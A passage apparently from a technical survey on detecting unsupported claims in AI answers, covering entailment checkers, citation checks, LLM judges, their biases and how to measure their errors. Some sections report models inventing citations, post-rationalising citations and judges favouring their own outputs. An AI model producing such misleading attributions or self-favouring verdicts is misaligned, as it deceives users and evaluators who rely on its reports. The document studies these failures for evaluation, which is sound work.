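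The model can judge the claim correctly if it receives both passages together. *MiniCheck* suggests this for claims that need several documents, but reports that it was unnecessary on the datasets studied. Oukelmoun and colleagues score 31 passages per document: the whole text and its halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. The whole text contains both dates, but a short detail is easier to miss in a long text. Another option is to check each date as a separate claim and check the comparison between them as part of the reasoning.

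Checking a claim against more passages raises the chance that an unsupported claim will pass. If each of 20 irrelevant passages independently had a 1 percent chance of scoring above the threshold, an unsupported claim would pass about 18 percent of the time. A threshold that works for one-page documents may therefore be too lenient for long ones.

### Small checkers and frontier models

Models still add unsupported content when they are given the source. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard on which the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI put such content into 6.5 to 19.2 percent of their summaries. The main benchmark for detecting it is LLM-AggreFact, which the *MiniCheck* paper introduced in 2024. The benchmark originally combined ten datasets of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a given document. The documents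 include news articles, meeting transcripts and Wikipedia passages, and models wrote most of the claims. The benchmark now includes an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, and its test set has 29,320 claims.

About 78 percent of these claims are supported, so a checker that passed everything would be right 78 percent of the time. The benchmark therefore uses balanced accuracy, which gives supported and unsupported claims equal weight, so passing everything scores 50 percent. The leaderboard calculates this for each of the eleven datasets and averages the results, so the smallest dataset, with 358 claims, counts as much as RAGTruth, with 16,371.

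MiniCheck, a 2024 model with only 770 million parameters, could match GPT-4, then a leading model, at checking claims, for a reported one four-hundredth of the cost. Its training data included artificial documents in which each fact in a claim needed two sentences to support it. Removing one of those sentences gave a near-identical document that no longer supported the claim, which taught the model to look for all of the evidence.

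By November 2026, the models with the highest averages on the leaderboard were "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability instead of writing text. The best, nimble-v4-max, has 27 billion parameters and averages 79.45 percent, and a version with 9 billion parameters averages 77.8 percent.

GauntletScore, a commercial checker, reached 79.51 percent. It checks each part of a claim with two decision models and, unless both confidently find the claim supported, with a general-purpose frontier model as well. It accepts a contradiction only if two of the models agree on it. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells it, estimate a 95 percent interval of 78.47 to 80.53, which includes nimble-v4-max's score. A single claim could reverse the lead, because one of the eleven datasets has only 57 unsupported claims and each is worth 0.08 points of the overall average.

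Hobbs and Hinson also ran the frontier model alone on a sample of 2,992 claims. The overall scores were close, but the errors were very different:

| Checker | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model alone | 79.5% | 20.3% | 79.6% |
| GauntletScore | 77.5% | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Decision model A | 67.8% | 10.5% | 78.7% |
| Decision model B | 66.6% | 11.0% | 77.8% |

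If one claim in twenty were unsupported, about one in six of the frontier model's flags would be correct, compared with one in four of decision model A's. But the frontier model would miss a fifth of the unsupported claims, while decision model A would miss a third. Which model is better depends on whether a missed error is worse than an unnecessary review.

GauntletScore still needed the frontier model for about four claims in five, which limits how much it saves by combining models. Hobbs and Hinson don't publish GauntletScore's cost, and they blacked out the spending figures in the run log they released. They describe another 2026 system, RAIM, which combines ten open models of four to nine billion parameters. On eight benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points below a frontier model at roughly 1/64 of the price.

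Small models can look much better on tests that resemble their training data. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained small models to name the type of error in a claim, such as a wrong entity or reversed cause and effect. On the paper's own benchmark, which was generated by the same procedure as the training data, these models reached a balanced accuracy of 91 to 92 percent, while the best general-purpose model reached 65 percent. On FRANK, an older dataset built by other researchers, the better-documented version of the small models scored 77.2 percent and GPT-5 scored 76.5.

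### "Not found" and "contradicted"

A history book contradicts the claim "The war began in 1848", while the Library of Congress page on the peace treaty neither supports nor contradicts it. To separate such cases, entailment models usually have three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. *MiniCheck* merges contradiction and neutral into "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual benchmark, also uses two labels, because the neutral label caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

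Merging "contradicted" and "not found" into one label can make a checker look better than it is. Suppose a test set has ten claims, of which the evidence supports five, contradicts two and doesn't settle three. A checker marks the five supported claims "supported" and the other five "not found". Its balanced accuracy is 100 percent with two labels but 67 percent with three, because it recognised neither contradiction.

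The number of labels also affects real comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, ElementCheck led VeriScore by five points with three labels, but with two labels their balanced accuracies on the same sentences were 73.8 and 74.4 percent.

The merged label can also make an explanation look worse than it is. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had three professional annotators check claims from models' answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. Of the 1,738 claims they could evaluate, the evidence contradicted 14 percent and did not settle 32 percent. Merging these groups would label 46.5 percent of the claims unsupported, which a reader could easily mistake for the share of false claims.

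"Not found" meant that the annotators had read the candidate pages and still couldn't decide. Only two claims in the dataset had no candidate page from an approved source, and the average claim had more than nine. Niwa and colleagues also let a single annotator's "supported" or "refuted" outweigh the others' "not enough information", because only the "supported" and "refuted" labels came with evidence. This is sensible, since failing to find a page is weak evidence that no such page exists.

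An entailment model can distinguish "contradicted" from "not found" by scoring support and contradiction separately. Oukelmoun and colleagues take the highest support score across all passages and subtract the highest contradiction score. A clearly negative result means "contradicted", and a result near zero means "not found" if both scores are low. The result is also near zero when both scores are high, so a checker should keep the two scores as well as the difference.

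### Outdated, conflicting and unreliable sources

High scores for both support and contradiction usually mean that the sources disagree, and systems handle this differently. Suppose one web page misprints the start of the war as 1848 and supports the claim with a score of 0.90, while another gives 1846 and contradicts it with a score of 0.95. The claim passes under *MiniCheck*'s rule, because one supporting document is enough. Oukelmoun and colleagues' rule subtracts the contradiction score from the support score, which gives −0.05, so the whole explanation fails. Wang and colleagues treat an unresolved conflict as "not enough information". A user who sees only the final label can't tell that the evidence was the same.

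Counting pages doesn't resolve such conflicts, because websites copy from each other and ten pages may repeat one misprint. GauntletScore is designed to count evidence from a common origin only once and to give more weight to better sources. But for the benchmark, Hobbs and Hinson switched off its search and its weighing of multiple sources, so their results don't show how well this works.

Some sources conflict because they were written at different times. "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may be true in January and false by June. The answers to 46 percent of Niwa and colleagues' questions could change in this way, so they attach a date to every verdict and give the model that date. This made a statistically significant difference to the scores of only three of the six models they tested, sometimes for the worse. Giving a model the date therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will use it.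 The evidence stored in benchmarks also goes out of date. *CAAFC* (2026) found mismatches between the dates of claims and their evidence in fact-checking datasets, and its system can replace the stored evidence with newer search results.

To exclude unreliable sources, Niwa and colleagues fixed a list of 1,397 web domains before searching. The list covers government bodies, universities, registered companies, members of the Japanese newspaper association and sites that Wikipedia editors had repeatedly accepted as references. They prefer this to a list of banned sites, which would miss bad sites that nobody has noticed yet. They also excluded two fact-checking sites, because an article there might already contain the verdict. This makes sense in a benchmark, but a person checking a real explanation has no reason to avoid good fact-checks.

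The model's own answer can also be an unreliable source if the verifier treats it as evidence. Niwa and colleagues gave LLM-jp-4, a small open model, the passage that settled each claim, and it labelled 54 percent of the claims as supported. When they added the user's question and the full answer containing the claim, that rose to 93 percent, although the prompt told the model to use this text only to work out what the claim referred to. The other three open models showed the same bias, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 were much less affected. It is therefore safer to withhold the surrounding text from a small verifier, although a splitter needs it to rewrite claims.

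### Checking citations

When an answer has citations, a checker can open each cited page and see whether it supports the sentence. The simplest failure is a cited page that doesn't exist, yet people still overlook it. Hobbs and Hinson mention a case in which a US court sanctioned three attorneys after eight of the nine citations from their firm's AI tool were found to be fictitious.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual measures. Citation precision is the share of citations that are correct, and citation recall is the share of statements that have a correct citation. Precision alone can be misleading. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how long a character in the novel *The Choice* is in a coma. The response cites three documents for the book's title, which was already in the question, but none for "three months",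 the answer the user wanted.

A correct citation also doesn't show that the model used the page. A model asked for the capital of Germany may answer "Berlin" from memory, then look for a document containing the word and cite it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. For a citation to be faithful in their sense, three things must hold:

- The document was among those the model retrieved.
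- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Some systems fail the last condition by design, because they write the answer first and search for citations afterwards. Others write the answer and citations together, with the documents in the prompt. Wallat and colleagues adapted a method used on chains of thought to test such answers for post-rationalisation, and found it in up to 57 percent of citations.

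An ordinary citation check can't detect this, since the finished text may be identical in both cases. A partial test is to remove the cited document and ask again. If the model still writes "Berlin", it didn't need the document, although another retrieved page may have supplied the same fact. For someone who only wants to know whether the claim is true, a post-rationalised citation is as good as any other that supports it. But it misleads a reader who takes it as a sign that the model worked from the documents, and so trusts the uncited parts of the answer too.

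Research agents make citation checks more important because their reports can contain hundreds of claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a report can score well on overall quality even if nobody can verify some of its citations. DeepResearch Bench, a 2025 benchmark, scores citation accuracy separately from report quality.

Huang and colleagues compared claims from such reports with the wider scientific literature, not just the cited pages. Excluding the errors they had planted, 27 percent of the claims in their test set were unsupported. They had selected important and risky claims, so the rate for a whole report is probably lower. The figure also differs from a citation error rate, because a claim can match its citation and still count as unsupported if the cited paper is outdated or disputed, and a citation check doesn't cover claims that have no citation.

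### When a verdict can be relied on

A verdict is meaningful only if evidence exists. Huang and colleagues point out that their checker can compare a claim with published literature but can't run an experiment. It may therefore return "not found" for a true claim about a new result or about what happened inside a private company.

The search also has to find the evidence, and the model has to recognise it. Niwa and colleagues separated these abilities by giving six models the same claims with different amounts of help. The scores are macro-F1, averaged over the three labels:

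| What the model received | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| The passage that settles the claim | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages, including that passage | 0.46 | 0.71 |

The models performed fairly similarly when they were given the right passage. When they had to pick it out from other pages, the weakest did almost as badly as the weakest model with no evidence. A benchmark that supplies only the right passage, as many do, would not show this difference. Picking the passage out from other pages is still easier than a real search, because the researchers made sure it was there.

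Specific claims are easier to check because a source can directly confirm or contradict a date or a figure. A vague claim such as "Texas had long been close to the United States" could be supported by almost any history of the period. When Huang and colleagues needed claims that were certain to be true, they chose narrow ones, such as a particular statistic, over broad ones about which method was best in its field.

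Finally, the source must be authoritative for the specific claim, not just reputable in general. Niwa and colleagues accept company websites partly because stock exchange rules govern what listed companies publish about their own products. A company's website is a good source for whether its product has gone on sale. But another of their questions is whether Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency has recognised the effectiveness of a product called Cleverin. The agency's own statement is better evidence of that than the manufacturer's.

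## Using a language model as the judge

An entailment model only judges whether a passage supports a claim. With a suitable prompt, a general language model can also judge whether the three-year claim follows from the dates before it, whether an explanation leaves out something essential, or which of two explanations is better. The person who writes the prompt decides what counts as a fault, and small changes in the prompt's wording can change the verdicts considerably.

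Two papers from 2023 made it common to use a language model as the judge. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, credit Zheng and colleagues with formally introducing the practice under the name "LLM-as-a-judge". Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of chatbot answers to the open-ended questions of MT-Bench, a test they wrote for this purpose. GPT-4's preferences matched people's more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as two people's preferences matched.

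The other paper introduced G-Eval, which scores one text at a time. The prompt describes the task and a criterion, such as coherence on a scale of 1 to 5. The model first writes out the steps it will follow, then gives a score. G-Eval doesn't simply take the score the model writes. It weights each possible score s by the probability p(s) that the model assigns to it:

score = sum of p(s) × s over all possible scores

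If the model gives a probability of 0.6 to a score of 4 and 0.4 to a score of 3, the text scores 3.6. This weighted average separates texts that would otherwise all receive a 4.

Both papers compared judges with people's preferences or ratings. High agreement shows that a judge's verdicts reflect what readers value, which for explanations may be little more than plausibility. It doesn't show whether the judge finds false claims and broken steps, which has to be tested on items with known faults.

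### Choosing what to ask

A judge can return a comparison, a score or a verdict. Comparisons help someone choose between two explanations, but they don't show that either is sound. If one explanation says the war began in 1848 and another says 1850, a judge can prefer the first although both are wrong. Scores can rank many explanations, but someone has to set a cut-off, and one judge's 3 may be another's 4. A verdict such as "supported" or "contradicted" is usually the best choice for single claims, because evaluators can compare it directly with human labels and easily calculate a detection rate and a false alarm rate.

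The judge also needs a source to compare the claim with. Without one, "supported" means only that the claim agrees with whatever the judge model learned in training. A rubric, which is a list of criteria or required facts written in advance, specifies what the judge should check, while a general question such as "Is this explanation accurate?" leaves that open.

Here is a prompt for one claim from the Texas explanation, with a made-up passage as the source:

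> Decide whether the passage supports the claim. Use only the passage, not your own knowledge.
>
> Passage: The annexation of Texas took effect in December 1845. Fighting between the United States and Mexico began in April 1846, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1848.
>
> Claim: The Mexican–American War began in 1848.
>
> Copy the words from the passage that bear most directly on the claim, or write "none". Then explain in one sentence how they relate to the claim. Then give one verdict:
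>
> - supported: the passage shows that the claim is true
> - contradicted: the passage shows that the claim is false
> - not found: the passage does neither
>
> Reply with a JSON object containing "quote", "reason" and "verdict".

The judge should quote the words about April 1846 and answer "contradicted". Ordinary software can then confirm that the quotation appears in the passage. The prompt requires the quotation and the reason before the verdict because a model writes in order, so a reason written after the verdict can't have influenced it. Many current models also reason before they write any part of the reply. The prompt leaves out the rest of the explanation and the name of the model that wrote it, since either could sway the judge.

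Biskupski and Kleber tried four output formats on 37 models. Models with at least 1.5 billion parameters could reliably put the verdict in double brackets or include an object in JSON, a standard format that programs can read, but few returned only JSON. Asking for the verdict at the end gave inconsistent results. They also compared five styles of judge prompt on tasks such as spotting harmful content and factual errors. The best style depended heavily on the model, so a prompt that works well with one judge needs to be tested again with another.

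Using a panel of several judges makes the result depend less on one model's tendencies, but it costs more, and the panel's error rates depend on how the votes are combined. Mittal and Arike estimate that combining their three judges could raise the detection rate for planted illogical steps above 98 percent. But if one judge's flag were enough, the panel would also flag at least 30 percent of sound steps, because DeepSeek-V3.1 alone flags that many.

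### FACTS Grounding, a complete protocol

Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, put these choices together in a benchmark for long answers based on a document. People wrote 1,719 prompts, about half of which remain private. Each contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), a request, and an instruction to use only that document. The researchers excluded requests that needed mathematics, complex reasoning or expert knowledge. The protocol has four steps:

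1. The model under test writes a response.
2. Three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each decide whether the response properly addresses the request. The response is ineligible only if all three say it doesn't.
3. Each judge decides whether the prompt supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole response inaccurate.
4. Each judge's score is the share of responses it finds accurate, with ineligible responses counted as inaccurate. The final score is the average over the judges.

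Google DeepMind (2024) calls the two checks the "quality judge" and the "grounding judge". The quality check prevents models from gaining points by saying very little. For example, a model could answer a question about why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter by saying that the company "faced challenges". The document would support that answer, but it wouldn't explain the fall to the user. Disqualifying such responses lowered scores by 1 to 5 percent and moved Gemini 1.5 Flash from first place to second. The judges' macro-F1 scores on this task were only 55 to 61 against human labels, so requiring all three to agree was sensible.

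Jacovi and colleagues chose the grounding prompt by testing seven versions on about 400 human-labelled responses. The table shows three of the versions. Each cell gives the share of ungrounded responses that the judge caught, followed by the share of grounded responses that it wrongly flagged.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 27% / 7% | 5% / 4% | 6% / 1% |
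| A label for each sentence, with a supporting excerpt | 66% / 35% | 44% / 5% | 68% / 17% |
| The same, with a double-check | 74% / 49% | 63% / 21% | 82% / 39% |

When GPT-4o was asked for a single verdict on each response, it passed nearly all of them. It was still right 84.7 percent of the time because most responses were grounded. With the sentence-by-sentence prompt, its accuracy fell to 80.5 percent, but it caught ten times as many ungrounded responses. Choosing by accuracy would have favored the worse prompt, but Jacovi and colleagues chose by macro-F1 and selected the sentence-by-sentence prompt for Gemini and GPT-4o. For Claude they selected a different prompt, which caught 55 percent of ungrounded responses and wrongly flagged 11 percent of grounded ones.

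The prompt's wording also mattered. The sentence-by-sentence prompt told the judge to be very strict and to quote an excerpt that fully supports the sentence. Compared with a version without these instructions, it caught 13 percentage points more of the ungrounded responses with Claude and Gemini and 21 points more with GPT-4o, while false alarms rose by only 1 to 6 points. Asking for reasons first seems to have mattered less. The whole-response prompt told the judge to think step by step before answering, but the sentence-by-sentence prompt did much better even though it put each label before its reason. Only about 50 or 60 of the test responses were ungrounded, so differences of a few points mean little.

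*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, December 2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark. It keeps the original requests and documents but uses two new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a revised prompt. On 320 labelled responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 49 percent of the ungrounded ones and wrongly flagged 17 percent of the rest. GPT-5 caught 68 percent and wrongly flagged 27 percent. With the old prompt, GPT-5 had caught only 28 percent and wrongly flagged 7 percent. The new judges are therefore stricter, but they still miss about a third to a half of the ungrounded responses.

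Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest grounding score in that paper, at 74.2 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9), GPT-5 (69.6) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0) followed, with scores too close to rank, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1. The stated margins of two or three points cover chance variation in the sample of prompts but not the judges' mistakes, which need a separate correction. Newer models have since come out, and according to Doroshenko, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led two other tests in the suite in March 2026, one on using web search and one on recalling facts from memory.

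### Judging the steps of an argument

A document can show whether the war began in 1846, but someone still has to check whether the conclusion follows from the dates. C2-Faith (Mittal and Arike, March 2026) tested three judges on this kind of check, using 450 mathematical solutions in their original, flawless form and with one illogical step planted in each. In one test, the judge saw a single step and the steps before it. In the other, it saw the whole solution and had to name the faulty step.

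| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step shown: broken steps caught | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| One step shown: sound steps flagged | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Whole solution shown: exact step named | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Whole solution shown: some step flagged | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
| Whole solution shown: flawless solutions flagged | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

The judges also flagged about half of the flawless solutions, so the fourth row alone can make them look better at finding flawed solutions than they are. If one solution in five contained such a flaw, only about 37 percent of o4-mini's flags would be on flawed solutions. When a judge flagged a flawed solution, it named a step within two of the right one 76 to 81 percent of the time, and its misses were usually too early. The flagged step is therefore a reasonable place for a person to start reading,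 but the broken step may come a little later.

Showing the judge one step at a time makes it easier to tell which step is wrong, but each step is another chance for a false alarm. The typical solution had 13 steps. If o4-mini checked each one separately, wrongly flagged 10.4 percent of sound steps and made its mistakes independently, it would flag at least one step in about 76 percent of flawless solutions, compared with the 40 percent it flagged when it read them whole. Step-by-step checking works best when a second check reviews the flagged steps before anyone rejects the explanation.

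Judges were much worse at detecting missing steps. Mittal and Arike removed between 10 and 70 percent of the middle steps and had the judges score completeness from 0 to 4. With 70 percent removed, the judges gave average scores of 2.9 to 3.3. The reference score was 2.2, which GPT-4.1 produced when also given the original solution and told which steps were missing. Because the reference score also came from a model, the exact size of the gap is uncertain. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with the reference scores, so adjusting the cut-off wouldn't solve the problem.

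With a list of required facts, the judge has something definite to check for. Cheng and colleagues use such lists in another part of the FACTS suite, where models answer questions about images. For each question, people wrote down the facts that an answer must contain and other relevant facts. The judge gives one verdict on whether the answer includes the essential facts and another on whether it contradicts the list, the image or common knowledge. Measured against human labels, the first verdict had a macro-F1 of 72.3 and the second 78.2. If such a list for the Texas question included the dates of the annexation and the first fighting, an explanation that left out the start of the war would fail even if everything in it were true.

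### Biases and their remedies

When a language model judges two answers, their order can decide the result. Zheng and colleagues showed judges the same pairs in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, and Claude-v1 in only 24 percent. Adding worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency to 77.5 percent. The more dependable remedy is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a disagreement as a tie.

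Judges can also favour longer answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of its own list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91 percent of the time, but GPT-4, a stronger judge, did so only 9 percent of the time. These models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges, but both tests are easy to repeat with a new one. Judging one claim at a time avoids comparing answers and leaves little room for padding.

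Jacovi and colleagues found that judges rated responses from their own model 3.23 percent higher on average than responses from other models. To offset this, they averaged the scores of judges from three companies. But on short factual questions where the judge also had the correct answer, Cheng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked models the same way as a panel of judges from three companies. Having the correct answer probably reduces the effect of a judge's biases.

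The second version of FACTS Grounding uses judge models from only two companies, Google and OpenAI, and models from those companies took the first four places. A bias of about 3 percent would not explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's 12-point lead over Claude Opus 4.5, but it could easily change the order of the three models that scored between 69 and 70.

Confident wording also influences judges. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models, unlike people, marked down expressions of uncertainty. In the paper's own tests, cues suggesting confidence or greater length changed judges' verdicts even when the summaries being compared were identical. An explanation could therefore benefit from saying that the war "undoubtedly" began in 1848. To measure this effect in a particular judge, someone can submit each claim in plain, hedged and emphatic wording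 and count how often the verdict changes. Tapwal and colleagues also tested a remedy that makes the judge record its evidence before it decides.

### Whether the judge's reasons explain its verdict

A judge's reasons are also a model's explanation, so they too can be wrong or unrelated to the verdict. Mittal and Arike read o4-mini's comments on the planted steps. It tended to point to a contradiction when it caught a broken step, but wrote things like "directly follows" or "a valid next step" when it missed one. Someone reading only these comments would find the mistaken approvals as reassuring as the correct ones.

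Tapwal and colleagues tested whether irrelevant information influences judges' reasons. They collected 1,000 summaries, some from language models and some from older programs that pick sentences out of a document. A judge compared two summaries of the same document, one of each kind, under five conditions:

- no labels
- correct labels showing which kind of system wrote each summary
- the same labels swapped
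- a credible-looking badge that carried no information
- swapped labels, followed by the correct ones

The texts stayed the same throughout, so a judge that relied on them alone should give the same ranking and similar reasons every time.

To measure how labels affect rankings, Tapwal and colleagues calculate what share of the change in a judge's preferences goes to the summary that the labels favour. Suppose that without labels a judge prefers summary A in 50 percent of cases and B in 30 percent, and calls 20 percent ties. With labels that favour B, the figures become 30, 42 and 28 percent. B gains 12 points and ties gain 8, so 12 of the 20 points, or 60 percent, went to B. Reporting the 12 points as well as the percentage matters, because a tiny shift could score 100 percent.

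The test of the judge's reasons uses only cases where the judge gave the same ranking with swapped labels as with no labels. A program converts both sets of reasons into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how far apart they are. It also checks whether the reasons given with swapped labels are closer in meaning to a description of the favoured label. If the summaries and the ranking are unchanged but the reasons now praise qualities associated with the label, the label has influenced the reasons.

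Tapwal and colleagues found substantial effects of this kind with both labels and uninformative badges. They compared two remedies. One told the judge to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The other, Proof-Before-Preference, splits the work into separate turns:

1. The judge writes a short note on each summary for each criterion, citing passages from the source document. It can't change these notes later.
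2. It gives scores using only the notes.
3. The scores are added up to give a ranking, and the judge's written justification comes last.

Proof-Before-Preference made rankings and reasons markedly more stable. Reasoning through the criteria alone protects less well, because a judge that already leans towards one summary can pick points that favour it under every criterion. Fixed notes don't fully prevent this, since a label could already influence which passages the judge cites.

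A judge's reasons can be stable without being faithful, because it could ignore every label and still give the same misleading account of its decision each time. Reasons can also vary because the model's wording changes between runs, so anyone repeating the test should run the unlabelled version twice and subtract that variation. It is safer to use the judge's reasons to find evidence than to explain its decision. The quotation about April 1846 shows that the 1848 claim is false, whatever led the judge to choose it.

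### Where recent judges still fail

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on 9,852 items, grouped by type of error. The judges were five decision models, which don't write text, and gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose OpenAI model. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Type of error | Best decision model | gpt-6-sol |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts known facts | 78.9% | 81.6% |
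| Makes up facts | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| Conflicts with, or goes beyond, a supplied text | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Contradicts itself | 73.3% | 77.1% |
| Breaks an explicit instruction | 71.1% | 78.9% |

All but one of the judges were worse at finding contradictions within a text than at comparing a text with a source. Decision models fell furthest behind on contradictions and instructions, where the judge has to relate several parts of a text or check several conditions. The error types come from different datasets, so the data may explain part of the difference.

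In the third row, gpt-6-sol and the decision model pplx tie but make opposite kinds of mistakes. On those items, gpt-6-sol missed 5.9 percent of the errors and wrongly flagged 28.8 percent of sound responses, while pplx missed 31.5 percent and wrongly flagged 3.2 percent. If one response in twenty contained an error, about one in seven of gpt-6-sol's flags would be right, compared with just over half of pplx's. That makes gpt-6-sol better suited to a check where a person reviews every flag and a missed error would be serious, and pplx to one that rejects responses automatically.

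A judge's stated confidence doesn't reliably identify its mistakes. On average, gpt-6-sol reported at least 90 percent confidence in 88 percent of its verdicts, and those verdicts included 69 percent of its errors. The decision models were also overconfident, though most were less so than gpt-6-sol, and their confidence was informative enough to decide when to ask another model. Liu and colleagues had the best decision model handle the cases where its confidence was highest and pass the rest to a second model and sometimes a third. This raised balanced accuracy on conflicts with a supplied text to 84.6 percent, which was higher than gpt-6-sol's, at 1 to 3 percent of the cost.

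It helped little or not at all with self-contradictions and broken instructions. Simple majority voting among three decision models did worse than the best single model on three of the five types of error, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on HaluCheck, a benchmark in English and Chinese with planted errors. Some errors are small substitutions, such as saying that Samsung televisions run the operating system LG uses. The models had no source text and could answer "uncertain" for half a point. On English texts, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 77 percent of the time, uncertain 17 percent and wrong 7 percent. GPT-5.4 was right 63 percent of the time, uncertain 16 percent and wrong 21 percent.

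Finding the exact words at fault was harder. The passages Gemini 3.1 Pro marked matched the planted errors with an F1 score of 73, compared with 43 for GPT-5.4. A judge may therefore correctly flag an explanation as flawed but point to the wrong claim.

Agent records, which include plans, tool calls and results, were harder still to judge. Qiu and colleagues planted errors in them, such as a plan based on an unsupported assumption or a misread tool result. The best accuracy was 72 percent in English and 65 percent in Chinese. Several models scored about 50 percent in Chinese, the same as guessing. The models almost never answered "uncertain" on these records, so their answers gave little indication that the verdicts were unreliable.

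Newer models may do better. The errors were also artificial, though Qiu and colleagues report that scores on the benchmark correlate strongly with success at finding natural errors.

### What makes a judge reliable

Seeing the source helps a judge most when it can't be expected to know the facts. When Qiu and colleagues gave five Qwen3 models web search results, the models got better at detecting, locating and correcting errors. The search results generally helped more than letting the models reason first. The weaker models improved most, but could still do worse than the best models without search. A judge has to recognise which part of the evidence matters, and the Texas prompt makes this easier by limiting the question to one claim and the words that bear on it.

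Judges also do better when a step contains something definite to compare with what comes before. In Mittal and Arike's test, o4-mini caught 93 percent of broken steps in which only a number had changed, 95 percent of those with a changed operator such as plus or minus, and 81 percent of those with more extensive rewording. The subtraction of 1845 from 1848 is easy to check. A step such as "the annexation made war inevitable" is harder, because no calculation or single earlier sentence settles it. Mittal and Arike tested only mathematics, with one prompt for each task, so their detection rates may not carry over to historical or medical explanations.

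The judge should also be able to solve the task itself. In an early test on mathematics questions, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misjudged 14 of 20 cases with an ordinary prompt, 6 when it had to solve the problem first, and 3 when it had a reference solution. But having a solution can encourage a judge to check only the final answer, which is how the graders tested by Sun and colleagues overlooked faulty reasoning. One way to reduce this risk is to have the judge solve the problem or read a reference solution, and then ask it separately whether each step follows, with the final answer removed.

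## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting its scores

A published error rate applies to one judge, one prompt and one set of texts, so anyone who relies on a judge has to measure its errors on their own texts.

### Labelling a sample

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Draw a random sample of claims or explanations from real use.
2. Have at least two people label each item as sound or faulty without seeing the judge's verdict.
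3. Measure how far these people agree, and settle their disagreements.
4. Run the judge on part of the sample and compute its detection rate and false alarm rate.
5. Adjust the prompt and the cut-off until both rates are acceptable, then fix them.
6. Run the fixed judge on the rest of the sample, which played no part in the adjustments, and report those rates with intervals.

Raw agreement can mislead when faults are rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 claims as faulty but have only five of them in common. They agree on 90 claims, yet two people marking 10 claims each at random would agree on about 82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

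kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's October 2026 guidance on auditing judges also recommends chance-corrected measures for comparing a judge with people. When faults are rare, a judge that passes everything can look accurate, but its kappa, one such measure, is 0.

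How well people agree also limits how well a judge can be expected to do. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) groups items by how much people agree on them and, within each group, compares the judge with a person whose label was held out from the panel. Matching the panel on 70 percent of contested items may be a good result if the held-out person does no better, but 70 percent would be poor on items where people are unanimous.

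Small samples give wide confidence intervals. In the first section's example, the check caught 15 of 20 faulty claims and wrongly flagged 8 of 80 sound ones. The 95 percent confidence interval is 51 to 91 percent for its detection rate and 4 to 19 percent for its false alarm rate.

Because faults are often rare, a random sample of 200 claims may contain only 10 faulty ones. Annotators can find more by labelling extra claims that the judge flagged, but they then have to weight the results. Suppose a judge flags 140 of 1,000 claims and passes 860. Annotators label 100 claims from each group and find 32 faulty claims among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones. Each labelled claim represents 1.4 claims in the first group and 8.6 in the second, so the judge's estimated detection rate is 44.8 ÷ (44.8 + 8.6), or 84 percent. Without the weights, it would be 32 ÷ 33, or 97 percent. Finding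 one more faulty claim among the passed ones would lower the weighted estimate to 72 percent, so most of the extra labelling should go to claims that the judge passed.

### Why most flags can be wrong

The table shows what happens when a judge with a detection rate of 90 percent and a false alarm rate of 10 percent checks 1,000 claims.

| | 5% of claims faulty | 50% of claims faulty |
|---|---|---|
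| Faulty claims flagged | 45 of 50 | 450 of 500 |
| Sound claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 50 of 500 |
| Share of all claims flagged | 14% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are right | 32% | 90% |

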